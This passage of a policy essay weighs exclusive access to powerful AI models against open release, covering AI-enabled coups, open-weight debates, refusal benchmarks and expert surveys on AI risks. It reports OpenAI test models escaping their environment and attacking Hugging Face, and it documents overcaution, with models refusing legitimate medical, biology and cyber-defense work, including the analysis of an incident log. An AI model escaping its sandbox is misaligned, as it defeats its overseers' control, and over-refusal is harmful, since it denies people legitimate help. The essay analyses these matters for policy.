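Hacking has advanced the most, enough for OpenAI to place Astra at the highest level of its own risk scale. Davidson told AXRP that studies had shown persuasion to be further along than he had thought, but that he expected strategic planning to develop later. A company can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically checking its answers, whereas the results of a political plan take years to appear and depend on thousands of other people.

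A small group could govern alone only if the false premises became true. A company with the world's best hacking model could do great damage in 2026, but it would still need people to police the streets and keep hospitals open.

### What writers concluded from Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected organizations prompted some writers to look for a nearer-term version of the argument. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, an essay published the month after the model was announced, argues that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible because fewer people, with less expertise, could now disrupt important computer systems. The essay suggests that disruption at the right moment might be enough to change the outcome of a political crisis, even if the plotters could never defeat an army.

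That makes a crisis easier to start, but it helps less with winning one. After an attack on a country's networks, its soldiers and officials would still have to decide whom to obey. The essay also expects rivals and eventually open-weight models to catch up with Mythos. If they do, almost anyone could carry out such an attack, and the threat would come from wide access as much as from exclusive access.

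The essay's other concern, which applies even if no one ever attacks, is that Anthropic alone decided which organizations were important enough to protect and trustworthy enough to hold the model. The essay accepts that Anthropic behaved responsibly and praises the head start it gave defenders, but no law or agreed standard governed the choice. A country that cannot defend its own networks without an American company's permission has lost some of its independence. People planning a coup would also have a reason to pressure or infiltrate whichever company controls access. This concern does not depend on superintelligence or robot soldiers, because Anthropic was already exercising this power in April 2026.

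In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urge policymakers not to worry only about people misusing Mythos, but also to treat the model as a warning that humans could lose control of AI. If they are right, limiting access to a short list of trustworthy users offers only limited protection, because the danger would come from the model itself, including while its developer was still testing it.

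## Does restricting public access lower the risk or concentrate power?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, including criminals, but kept access for itself and about 50 organizations it chose. Any such restriction poses a dilemma because the more dangerous a capability is, the stronger the case for withholding it and the bigger the advantage for those who still have it.

### Jeremy Howard's warning

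Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, described this dilemma in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), three years before Mythos Preview. He was replying to a white paper whose authors included people connected to OpenAI and Google. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a regulator to enforce them, and possibly a license requirement for developers.

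Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will not be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A developer who has to guarantee safety can therefore only sell a narrow service and keep the model itself. People inside the company can retrain the model and study its parameters, so they can do far more with it than customers can. They can also use it to build the next model, which widens the gap. Anyone who wants power has a reason to steal the model, get a job that comes with control of it, or spend the roughly $100 million that a rival model cost at the time. Howard concluded that the rich and the unscrupulous would end up with the strongest AI, and that a licensing board would decide who else could have it.

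He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. People who caused harm would be liable for it, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and places such as chemical laboratories would be better protected. Open models would let many more experts look for threats.

Howard was right that developers would offer the public a narrower service than they gave a select few. But he expected the public to get so little access that it would fall hopelessly behind. In 2026, ordinary subscribers could use most of the leading models' capabilities.

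An incident in July 2026 undermines his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Rules that apply only once a model reaches customers would not have covered this incident.

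Howard's argument also relied on well-meaning people outnumbering malicious ones. A well-meaning majority protects society only if it can prevent or repair the harm a few people do, which may be true of hacking but is much less certain for an engineered disease.

### The case for keeping some abilities back

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, examined how risk changes as a developer opens up a model. It used seven levels of access, listed by CyberScoop, that range from fully closed to fully open. The levels in between include models that outsiders can query on the developer's servers and models that approved users can download. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* concludes that each increase in access raises the risk of malicious use, such as fraud or attacks on critical infrastructure, and the risk that people will discover dangerous abilities the developer didn't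 know about. At the highest levels of access, developers may also cut corners on safety as more of them compete.

IST found no such trend for bias, which it expects to fluctuate as access widens. This may be because wider access exposes more people to a biased model but also lets more people find and correct the bias. Restricting access is therefore a doubtful remedy for much of the harm from AI outputs, even if it works against criminals.

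These conclusions come from working-group meetings, interviews and a survey, so they are organized expert opinion rather than measurements. They also don't address what a developer might do with a model that nobody else can use, which was Howard's main concern.

The case for restriction is strongest in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in their own specialties. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case (Anthropic).

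The evidence that models help amateurs in a real laboratory is weaker. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, although they seemed to help with some steps. Many people in both groups failed to finish, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and developers have since released much stronger models.

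One company's restrictions also give the public limited protection if other companies don't have similar ones. Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wrote 398 biology questions that they think models should refuse to answer for the general public, and tested 52 models on them. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A malicious user needs only one model that will answer, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions. However, the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a stricter but more capable model may have information that DeepSeek-V3.1 lacks.

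### What refusing slurs and falsehoods costs the public

A model that refuses to write slurs can still do almost everything its users want. Correcting falsehoods makes a model more useful. These limits would affect how concentrated access is only if the training behind them damaged other abilities or made models refuse legitimate requests.

Safety training can damage other abilities. Researchers call the loss a safety tax, and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after the training:

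safety tax = score before − score after,

or zero if the score hasn't fallen. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports a significant drop on three reasoning benchmarks after researchers trained reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely. Training the models to refuse outright made them safer than training them to reason about safety first, but lowered their accuracy more. The paper describes the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

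Later work suggests that the size of the safety tax depends on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on shorter chains of reasoning reduces it. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning before safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) rewrote the refusals in its training examples to prevent needless refusals, and found negligible differences on six standard tests of general ability. None of this research isolates the effect of training against slurs or falsehoods, which may impair a model less than training against every kind of harmful request.

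The evidence that models wrongly refuse requests about offensive language is more direct. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to take on the identity of people from different social groups and then do ordinary language tasks. Qwen1.5-32B, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 17.3% of the time when judging how offensive a text was, 11.9% when judging politeness, and only 0.15% on a logic task. Such refusals would mostly inconvenience people who moderate or study hateful speech. They rose in Google's Gemma2 but fell sharply in newer Qwen and Llama models, so developers can avoid most of them with existing methods.

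### What restricting biology and hacking costs

Restrictions on biology take away much more. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave medical questions to Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. It also refused 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases, in which it was given a list of symptoms and asked for likely diagnoses. The other models refused almost none of the questions.

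All three other models correctly answered most of the exam questions that Fable 5 did not, so difficulty wasn't the reason. On every test where Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions, it was at least as accurate as the others on those it answered. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of the fallback to Opus 4.8 in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded. A doctor could still have asked Opus 4.8 the same questions directly, but the public lost any improvement Fable 5 might have offered on questions that hardly anyone would call dangerous. Anthropic has since reduced its biology blocks.

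Estimates of how often models refuse legitimate biology requests vary widely. Marshall and colleagues also wrote 144 harmless biology questions, and most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them. The strictest Claude models answered between 76% and 89%, and their wrong refusals were concentrated in subjects close to dangerous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of research tasks adapted from published papers. These tasks were longer and closer to dangerous work than most of Marshall's questions, and a single refusal can end a task with many steps.

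Wintermute and colleagues also hid real hazards in the data files of 46 innocent-sounding tasks. Agents refused between 1% and 62% of these tasks, and most agents refused the legitimate research more often than the concealed threats. The main cause was the companies' filters, which seem to react to alarming words. Such filters may block an antivenom researcher's request to design molecules that bind to cobra toxin, but allow a request to produce the protein in an attached file, even if that protein is a toxin.

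A high refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. A better one, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, is

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

By Marshall's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses 96.4% of the dangerous questions and 23.7% of the harmless ones, so its *J* is about 0.73. Opus 4.8 refuses slightly fewer dangerous questions but has a *J* above 0.8, because it answers many more of the harmless ones. Similarly, Weidener and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 was the best of 19 models at distinguishing protein-design tasks by risk but ranked only seventh in how often it refused.

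In cybersecurity, the restrictions also obstruct people who defend the public. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems from professional attackers in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those for help making systems harder to break into. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorized or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The models may have learned to refuse requests with such claims more often because attackers make the same claims.

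The same problem arose with newer models in a real emergency. When escaped OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, its staff did not yet know who the attacker was and tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

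### Marginal risk when both sides can use the model

Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on what attackers and defenders could each do without the model. Let *A* be the extra harm that attackers would do if everyone got it, and *D* the extra harm that defenders would prevent. Under trusted access, vetted defenders keep a share *s* of the defensive benefit, and a share *l* of the attackers' gain leaks out through stolen accounts or jailbreaks. Compared with full release, the restriction reduces harm if

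(1 − *l*) · *A* > (1 − *s*) · *D*.

The left side is the harm the restriction prevents, and the right side is the protection it takes away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *D* is 150, *s* is 0.8 and *l* is 0.1. The restriction then prevents 90 units of harm and removes 30 units of protection. It is worth having even though defenders gain more from the model than attackers do, because vetting preserves most of the defensive benefit.

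If criminals can already get 80% of the same help from an open-weight model, *A* falls to 20 and the restriction prevents only 18 units of harm. If defenders also use the open-weight model, *D* falls to 30 and the restriction adds 6 units, so it still does a little good. But if defenders' employers forbid the model, or nobody has set it up, *D* stays at 150 and the restriction adds 30 units, more than it prevents. Restrictions can backfire when attackers switch to the substitute more readily than defenders do.

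Nobody has measured these quantities, but they probably differ between hacking and biology. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, attackers can no longer exploit it, so even a short head start can give defenders a lasting benefit. But a head start of a few weeks does little to protect people from a new virus. If Amodei is right about how slow biological defense is, *A* is large compared with *D* and restrictions on biology should last longer.

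The formula also leaves out harm by those exempt from the restriction. That harm belongs on the right side, with the restriction's other downsides. It may be small when a bank gets a bug-finding tool two months early, but it could outweigh everything else if the capability were enough to help someone stage a coup.

### The Open Weights letter and its critics

Howard's position gained powerful supporters in July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies among the signers. The immediate cause of the letter was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

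The signers argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". A closed model can be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and customers who depend on it have no alternative. They argued that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders abilities comparable to attackers'. They admitted that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they considered a ban the wrong response.

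OpenAI and Google signed the letter later, though they mostly sell closed models. The letter didn't commit any signer to releasing its own best model. Axios observed that a company's business often predicts its view. For example, Nvidia, an early signer, sells more chips when more organizations run their own models, while Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

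Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, and thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. But he disputed the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so that the matter could be settled case by case.

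Tests of that kind could help estimate *A*. They would work only if all countries took part, as Amodei acknowledged, because anyone can download a model released elsewhere. His first priority, though, was to keep authoritarian states from building stronger AI than the United States. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that this is an argument about which state should hold a dangerous capability, which may be sound American policy but isn't a safety argument. Other countries could reasonably fear an American lead too.

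### Could trusted access be fairer?

The simplest improvement would be for developers to publish their criteria for trusted access, explain each rejection and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

Academics who meet the published criteria for an AI access program may still be unable to use the model. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten existing programs and found explicit eligibility criteria in nine. But in eight or nine, the terms didn't clearly allow a researcher to use the award without a university's approval. Six didn't specify how long access would last, and at least five didn't make clear who would be liable if something went wrong.

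Vetting also has to happen outside the conversation, because Campbell's results suggest that models distrust users who only claim to be authorized. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that users of the most capable systems verify their identity, and that the provider log their activity and be able to withdraw their access. This makes abuse by customers easier to trace but does nothing about abuse by the provider, which would also hold a detailed record of its customers' most sensitive work. If a company loses access while under attack, an appeal that takes weeks would come too late to help.

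*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes several ways to favor cyber defenders. A developer could give many security researchers monitored access to dangerous capabilities, or work with a small group whose software protects many others. In the most restrictive arrangement, the model's owner, perhaps a government, lets hardly anyone use it but runs simulated attacks on other organizations' systems as a service. Thousands of organizations could benefit without getting the capabilities themselves, but the owner would learn where all of them are weakest.

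### Sharing the capability, or releasing it later

Giving full access to several independent organizations, such as rival companies, universities and different branches of government, would prevent any one of them from having a monopoly. Each could use the model to check for abuse by the others. But every additional holder is another possible source of a leak. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *q* of losing control of its access in a year, the probability of at least one leak is

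1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each holder independently had a 2% chance of a theft, an invented figure, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with five holders and 64% with fifty. The danger is greatest if the holders have copies of the weights, because a developer can't recall a stolen model the way it can close a stolen account. Five holders may therefore be a better compromise than fifty, though five organizations could collude more easily, and everyone else would still depend on their goodwill.

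A time limit would make a restriction expire after, say, three months unless an outside body renewed it. This suits software flaws, which defenders can fix in the meantime. Howard warned that bad rules are hard to undo once somebody profits from them, and a time limit would at least make those who want to keep a rule justify each extension. It would not take back anything the early users had gained. No fixed date makes biological knowledge safe to release, and if the outside body renewed a restriction on it every time, exclusive access would become permanent.

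Developers could also release open weights after a delay, for example by publishing each model's weights when its successor appears. Researchers could then study a recent model in full, and customers would have an alternative if a company cut off their access. Open-weight models already trail the frontier without such a policy, and the gap held steady at four months in the first half of 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

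Under this policy, restrictions only delay public access. If the lag stays at four months, abilities too dangerous to release today will be available to download in four months, without enforceable safeguards. Developers would have to make exceptions for these abilities, perhaps by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, and whoever decided on the exceptions would face the original dilemma again.

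### Watching and limiting the developer

Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could make exclusive access less dangerous without the model being shared more widely. They would see unreleased models, the instructions staff give those models and the records of how staff use them. Like the teams that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' test, they could examine a model's parameters and training data, without creating another copy that someone might steal.

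Outside auditors would still depend on the company for what they see. If they can't warn a regulator or the public without the company's permission, the company can ignore whatever they find. Auditing also lets outsiders learn what a model can do without letting them use it, so a small company excluded from the best cybersecurity model would be no better protected.

The most demanding remedies restrict the developer as well as the public. One would require a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell to limit its own use of it, for instance to safety testing and repairs that outsiders can check. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and proposes a boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system, regardless of who would have access. The break-in at Hugging Face supports some limit of this kind, because the models did the damage while still in OpenAI's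 testing program. Howard's argument does too, because a company gains much less from being exempt from restrictions on public access if it cannot use a dangerous model to build the next one.

Outsiders would struggle to verify a limit on a company's internal use of its own model, since the company can run the model on its own computers without telling anyone. A strict limit would also prevent valuable work, such as searching for flaws in the software that hospitals use, while a rival in another country carried on. And because the developer usually makes the first judgment about how dangerous its model is, a rule that restricts its own use of dangerous models gives it a reason to judge the model safe.

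## How do researchers rank the two when asked?

In several surveys, people who study AI have judged which of its risks are worst. None of the surveys described here covered concentrated access itself, but respondents rated related risks such as power centralization, authoritarian control and inequality. The most detailed comparison comes from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, which used one severity scale for every category in the AI Risk Repository.

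### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these ways, 163 completed the survey. The team also put a self-nomination form online and approached others through professional networks. The final panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Each had worked for at least two years in a relevant job or made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance, and most had done both.

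About 45% of the panel worked at universities and another 24% at other research organizations. Only nine members worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. Some came from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study. Almost four-fifths of the panel lived in Europe or North America. The panel therefore represents people who work on AI risk better than it represents everyone who works on AI, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no say in the analysis.

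Experts rated severity only for the categories they said they knew about. The number qualified to rate a category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency, with 80 for power centralization and 71 for false information. This kept people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but partly different groups rated the two risks. If specialists in power centralization are more pessimistic by temperament than specialists in false information, the scores will reflect that too.

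The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The survey form for the second and third rounds came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

Each expert rated severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they worried that a more specific one, such as one that named a share of national income, would steer people's answers. But this means one expert may have imagined voluntary company policies while another imagined strict laws.

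The experts then spread their 100 percentage points over the five levels of harm. When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any type would reach, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. An expert who thought false information would kill almost nobody but cost the world $200 billion would therefore have counted it as catastrophic. An expert who expected no financial loss from power centralization but thought it would lock in authoritarian rule around the world would also have counted it as catastrophic.

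### Power centralization and false information score almost the same

Under business as usual, the average severity on the five-point scale was 3.47 for power centralization and 3.44 for false information. Both were in the top five, alongside dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which each scored 3.49. A range of 0.05 points is too narrow to rank these five risks meaningfully.

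The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more. The panel gave power centralization an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and false information a 12.8% chance.

| Category | Experts qualified to rate it | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
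| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Unfair discrimination | 100 | 3.44 or lower | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| Toxic content | 58 | 3.44 or lower | Over 5% | 5–10% |
| Unequal performance | 89 | 3.44 or lower | Over 5% | 5–10% |

The ranges in the table follow from the study's overall findings. Discrimination, toxic content and unequal performance were not in the top five for severity, so none of them can have scored above false information. With mitigations, five of the 24 categories stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe, including power centralization but no form of output harm. The other 19 were between 5% and 10%.

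The gap of 5.2 percentage points between power centralization and false information could be due to chance in who took part. The 95% confidence interval is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. If no expert had rated both risks, the interval for the difference would be about −3 to 13 percentage points. Some did rate both, so this is only an approximation, but it suggests that a different panel might have reversed the order.

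The averages also hide a small difference in the opposite direction. Catastrophe counts as 5 on the scale, so it is possible to remove it from each average and see what the experts expected if no catastrophe occurred:

power centralization: (3.47 − 5 × 0.180) / 0.820 ≈ 3.13

false information: (3.44 − 5 × 0.128) / 0.872 ≈ 3.21.

The panel expected slightly more harm from false information in the more likely case that neither risk led to catastrophe. The difference is too small to be strong evidence by itself, but it fits the evidence so far. False answers already cause modest harm, while the worst effects of concentrated power remain hypothetical.

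False information ranks fifth for average severity but no higher than seventh for probability of catastrophe, so it would be a lower priority for policymakers who care mainly about avoiding catastrophe. At least six risks have a higher probability: dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), power centralization, AI that pursues its own goals (about 17%), competition between developers (16.6%) and failures of governance (about 14%).

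### What mitigations would change

The panel expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. These reductions could easily reverse the order of power centralization and false information, which were only 0.03 points apart before mitigation.

The chance of catastrophe from power centralization fell by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%, while the chance from competition between developers fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. Two of the experts' comments suggest why power centralization might be harder to reduce. One argued that the likely mitigations target safety and would do little about competition, while antitrust cases move slowly. Another thought that minor adjustments could not correct such a distorted market and that governments would have to intervene on an unprecedented scale.

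Some comments on false information were even more pessimistic. One expert doubted that any amount of money could keep losses below $100 billion over five years. Most of the panel must have disagreed, because the panel as a whole put the chance of catastrophe from false information at no more than 10% with mitigations in place.

MIT notes that many established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. By that standard, both risks require action under business as usual, and power centralization would require more than the pragmatic measures. But the 10% line is only a convenient reference point, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

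### What the experts were worried about

The published comments on power centralization are mostly about money and markets. One expert noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 stock index, which are now mainly AI companies, made up 38% of its value. Another feared that large developers would use their control over computing power and distribution to drive promising startups out of business, and estimated that investors would lose between $100 million and $10 billion. A third thought that extremely rich AI companies might buy up property and raise housing costs.

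Two comments come closer to access concentration. One expert worried that poorer countries would fall behind because richer ones could build better AI systems and respond faster. Another imagined the three largest AI companies selling people's data to a government for surveillance. In the published comments on this category, no expert mentioned a coup, or a dangerous model that only a few organizations can use. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about exclusive access. Much of it may reflect the fear that a few companies will become too rich.

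The score for false information has a similar problem. The expert who mentioned the $100 billion threshold relied heavily on scams, which belong in another category, and put Australia's scam losses at around $10 billion a year. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted about A$2 billion in reported losses for 2024, although many victims never report theirs. The same expert suggested that one viral, AI-generated post about a country's trade deficit could lead to tariffs worth trillions. A second expert made an argument that is mostly about propaganda, writing that fascist governments have no reason to stop falsehoods because falsehoods keep them in power.

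Others wrote about honest errors. One pointed out that false bug reports written by AI were wasting the time of volunteers who maintain free software that large companies and governments rely on. Another expert was less concerned, arguing much as Simon, Altay and Mercier do that people follow few sources of information and that many already believe false things from the mainstream media.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are. They agreed that people and organizations using AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralization, the highest rating on the scale. For discrimination, they gave the healthcare sector the second-highest rating, because errors in medicine harm people immediately.

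### How far to trust the probabilities

The panel's estimates are very high in absolute terms. It gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these were separate events with a probability of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation because they did not ask about the combined probability, and one catastrophe could count under several categories. For example, a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus might involve dangerous capabilities, weapons and poor governance. Even so, readers who find an 85% chance of catastrophe within five years implausible have reason to doubt the individual figures.

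The definition explains part of the result. A loss of $100 billion spread over five years is $20 billion a year, and some experts thought AI-enabled cybercrime and fraud had already passed that level. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. Research on long-range forecasting has also found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do.

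The experts' ranking could still be right if they exaggerated every risk to a similar extent, but they may have exaggerated some more than others. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, and that they disagreed more about risks with no historical record. Saeri and colleagues include power centralization among these risks.

The ratings are also older than the publication date suggests. The last round took place in November 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the experts had not seen any of the restricted releases of 2026 or the US government's part in deciding who could use the newest models. Those events might have led them to rate power centralization higher, although how quickly OpenAI caught up with Anthropic could have reassured some of them. That round also came before the worst of Grok's sexualized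 images, which might have raised the scores for toxic content.

### When experts choose their top three concerns

Saeri and colleagues also showed everyone the full list of 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most over the next five years. This avoids the problem of different groups rating different risks.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
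| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each chosen three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% of them. Almost twice that share picked power centralization, but more than three-quarters left it out of their top three, so the experts were far from a consensus.

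False information, one of the five most severe risks in the ratings, did not make this list. The experts were more concerned about two related categories: "disinformation, surveillance and influence," which includes deliberate propaganda, and "loss of consensus reality," in which personalized AI content leaves people without a shared understanding of the facts. False statements from models could contribute to both, but neither is quite output harm, because the first requires someone with bad intentions and the second is a long-term effect on society.

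Power centralization ranked 1.4 percentage points ahead of disinformation, a difference of at most four people. Combining the two information risks might put them first instead. The share of experts who chose at least one of them must be between 22.1%, if nearly everyone who chose one also chose the other, and 43.7%, if nobody chose both. Across most of that range, information risks would rank above power centralization.

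This question more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that, among people who work on AI risk, power centralization is a more common top concern than false information, discrimination, toxic content or unequal performance when each is a separate option. The severity ratings also support this conclusion.

### The AI Impacts survey

An earlier and much larger survey produced a different order. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). All had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Most therefore build or study AI systems, whereas the Delphi panel specialized in the risks.

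In one part of the survey, researchers read short descriptions of possible developments and said how much concern each deserved. For AI that makes it easy to spread false information, 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme". The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations, and 71% for AI that worsens inequality by benefiting some people far more than others. Biased systems that make existing injustice worse drew less concern than any of these.

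The lead of 13 percentage points for false information is too large to be an accident of sampling. More researchers considered this risk serious, but they didn't necessarily consider it worse than the others. A researcher could answer "extreme" for authoritarian control and "substantial" for false information, and the percentages would count both answers equally.

The descriptions match the two risks only loosely. The one about false information gave deepfakes as its example, which suggests deliberate deception more than a chatbot's unintentional errors. The one about authoritarian rulers controlling their populations isn't specifically about exclusive access either, because a ruler could do this with widely available technology, as the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition shows.

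The survey is now best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time. It began less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and progress has since been faster than the respondents expected. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents thought it would take 22 years before AI had an even chance of being able to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model had produced its 722 manuscripts, although journals had not yet judged them. People who expected such abilities to be decades away had less reason to worry about who would control them first.

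Even in 2023, though, when these researchers were highly concerned about false information, many also took extreme outcomes seriously. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

### What experts and the public say

The Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts lived in the United States and had spoken at or written papers for recent AI conferences. Pew found that 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In each group, 55% were that concerned about biased decisions.

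Experts and the public rarely agreed this closely. The experts were far more optimistic about AI in general, and only 25% of them were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Since they don't dislike the technology in general, their concern about inaccurate information probably comes from using these models every day and seeing how often they are wrong.

Pew's list of concerns did not include concentrated power, so its results cannot be used to rank the two risks. They do show that harmful output is a common worry among both experts and the public. More than half of each group also had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That is closer to a worry about who controls AI, though people may distrust a company for its carelessly made products as much as for its power.

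In a smaller study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the most extreme dangers, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control.

Field's division matters to any ranking that includes power centralization, though he did not ask about either risk compared here. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool would mainly care who holds it, since a small group with the best tool could be very dangerous. Someone who expects AI to escape human control may worry less about which company owns it, because no owner would stay in charge for long.

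### Rankings by individual researchers

Some researchers have published their priorities. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups about as important as a takeover by AI itself, and more neglected. Many people who study AI takeover believe it could permanently end human control over the future, so Davidson's comparison places coups among the most serious AI risks. However, he was not comparing coups with false or biased outputs. He also researches coups himself, and people tend to choose subjects they already consider important.

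Anthropic's Dario Amodei sorted the dangers of powerful AI into five groups in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). One was the use of AI to seize or keep power, and he named AI companies, including his own, among those who might do it. Chatbots' everyday errors and biases were not among the five. His subject was danger to whole civilizations, so leaving them out doesn't mean he considers them trivial.

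Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, gives more space to harmful outputs in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He lists 12 immediate threats from generative AI, starting with mass-produced political disinformation and including accidental misinformation and discrimination. Concentrated power isn't a separate item, but much of the book is about how large technology companies use their influence to avoid regulation. He sees the companies' power as one reason harmful outputs continue.

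The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, takes that argument further. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West put the concentration of power in large technology companies at the center of AI policy. They were wary of relying on audits that check algorithms for bias, because these can leave the companies' power untouched or even strengthen it, since a large company can afford to pass an audit more easily than a small competitor can. They are among the clearest examples of researchers who care about biased outputs but would start with the companies that produce them.

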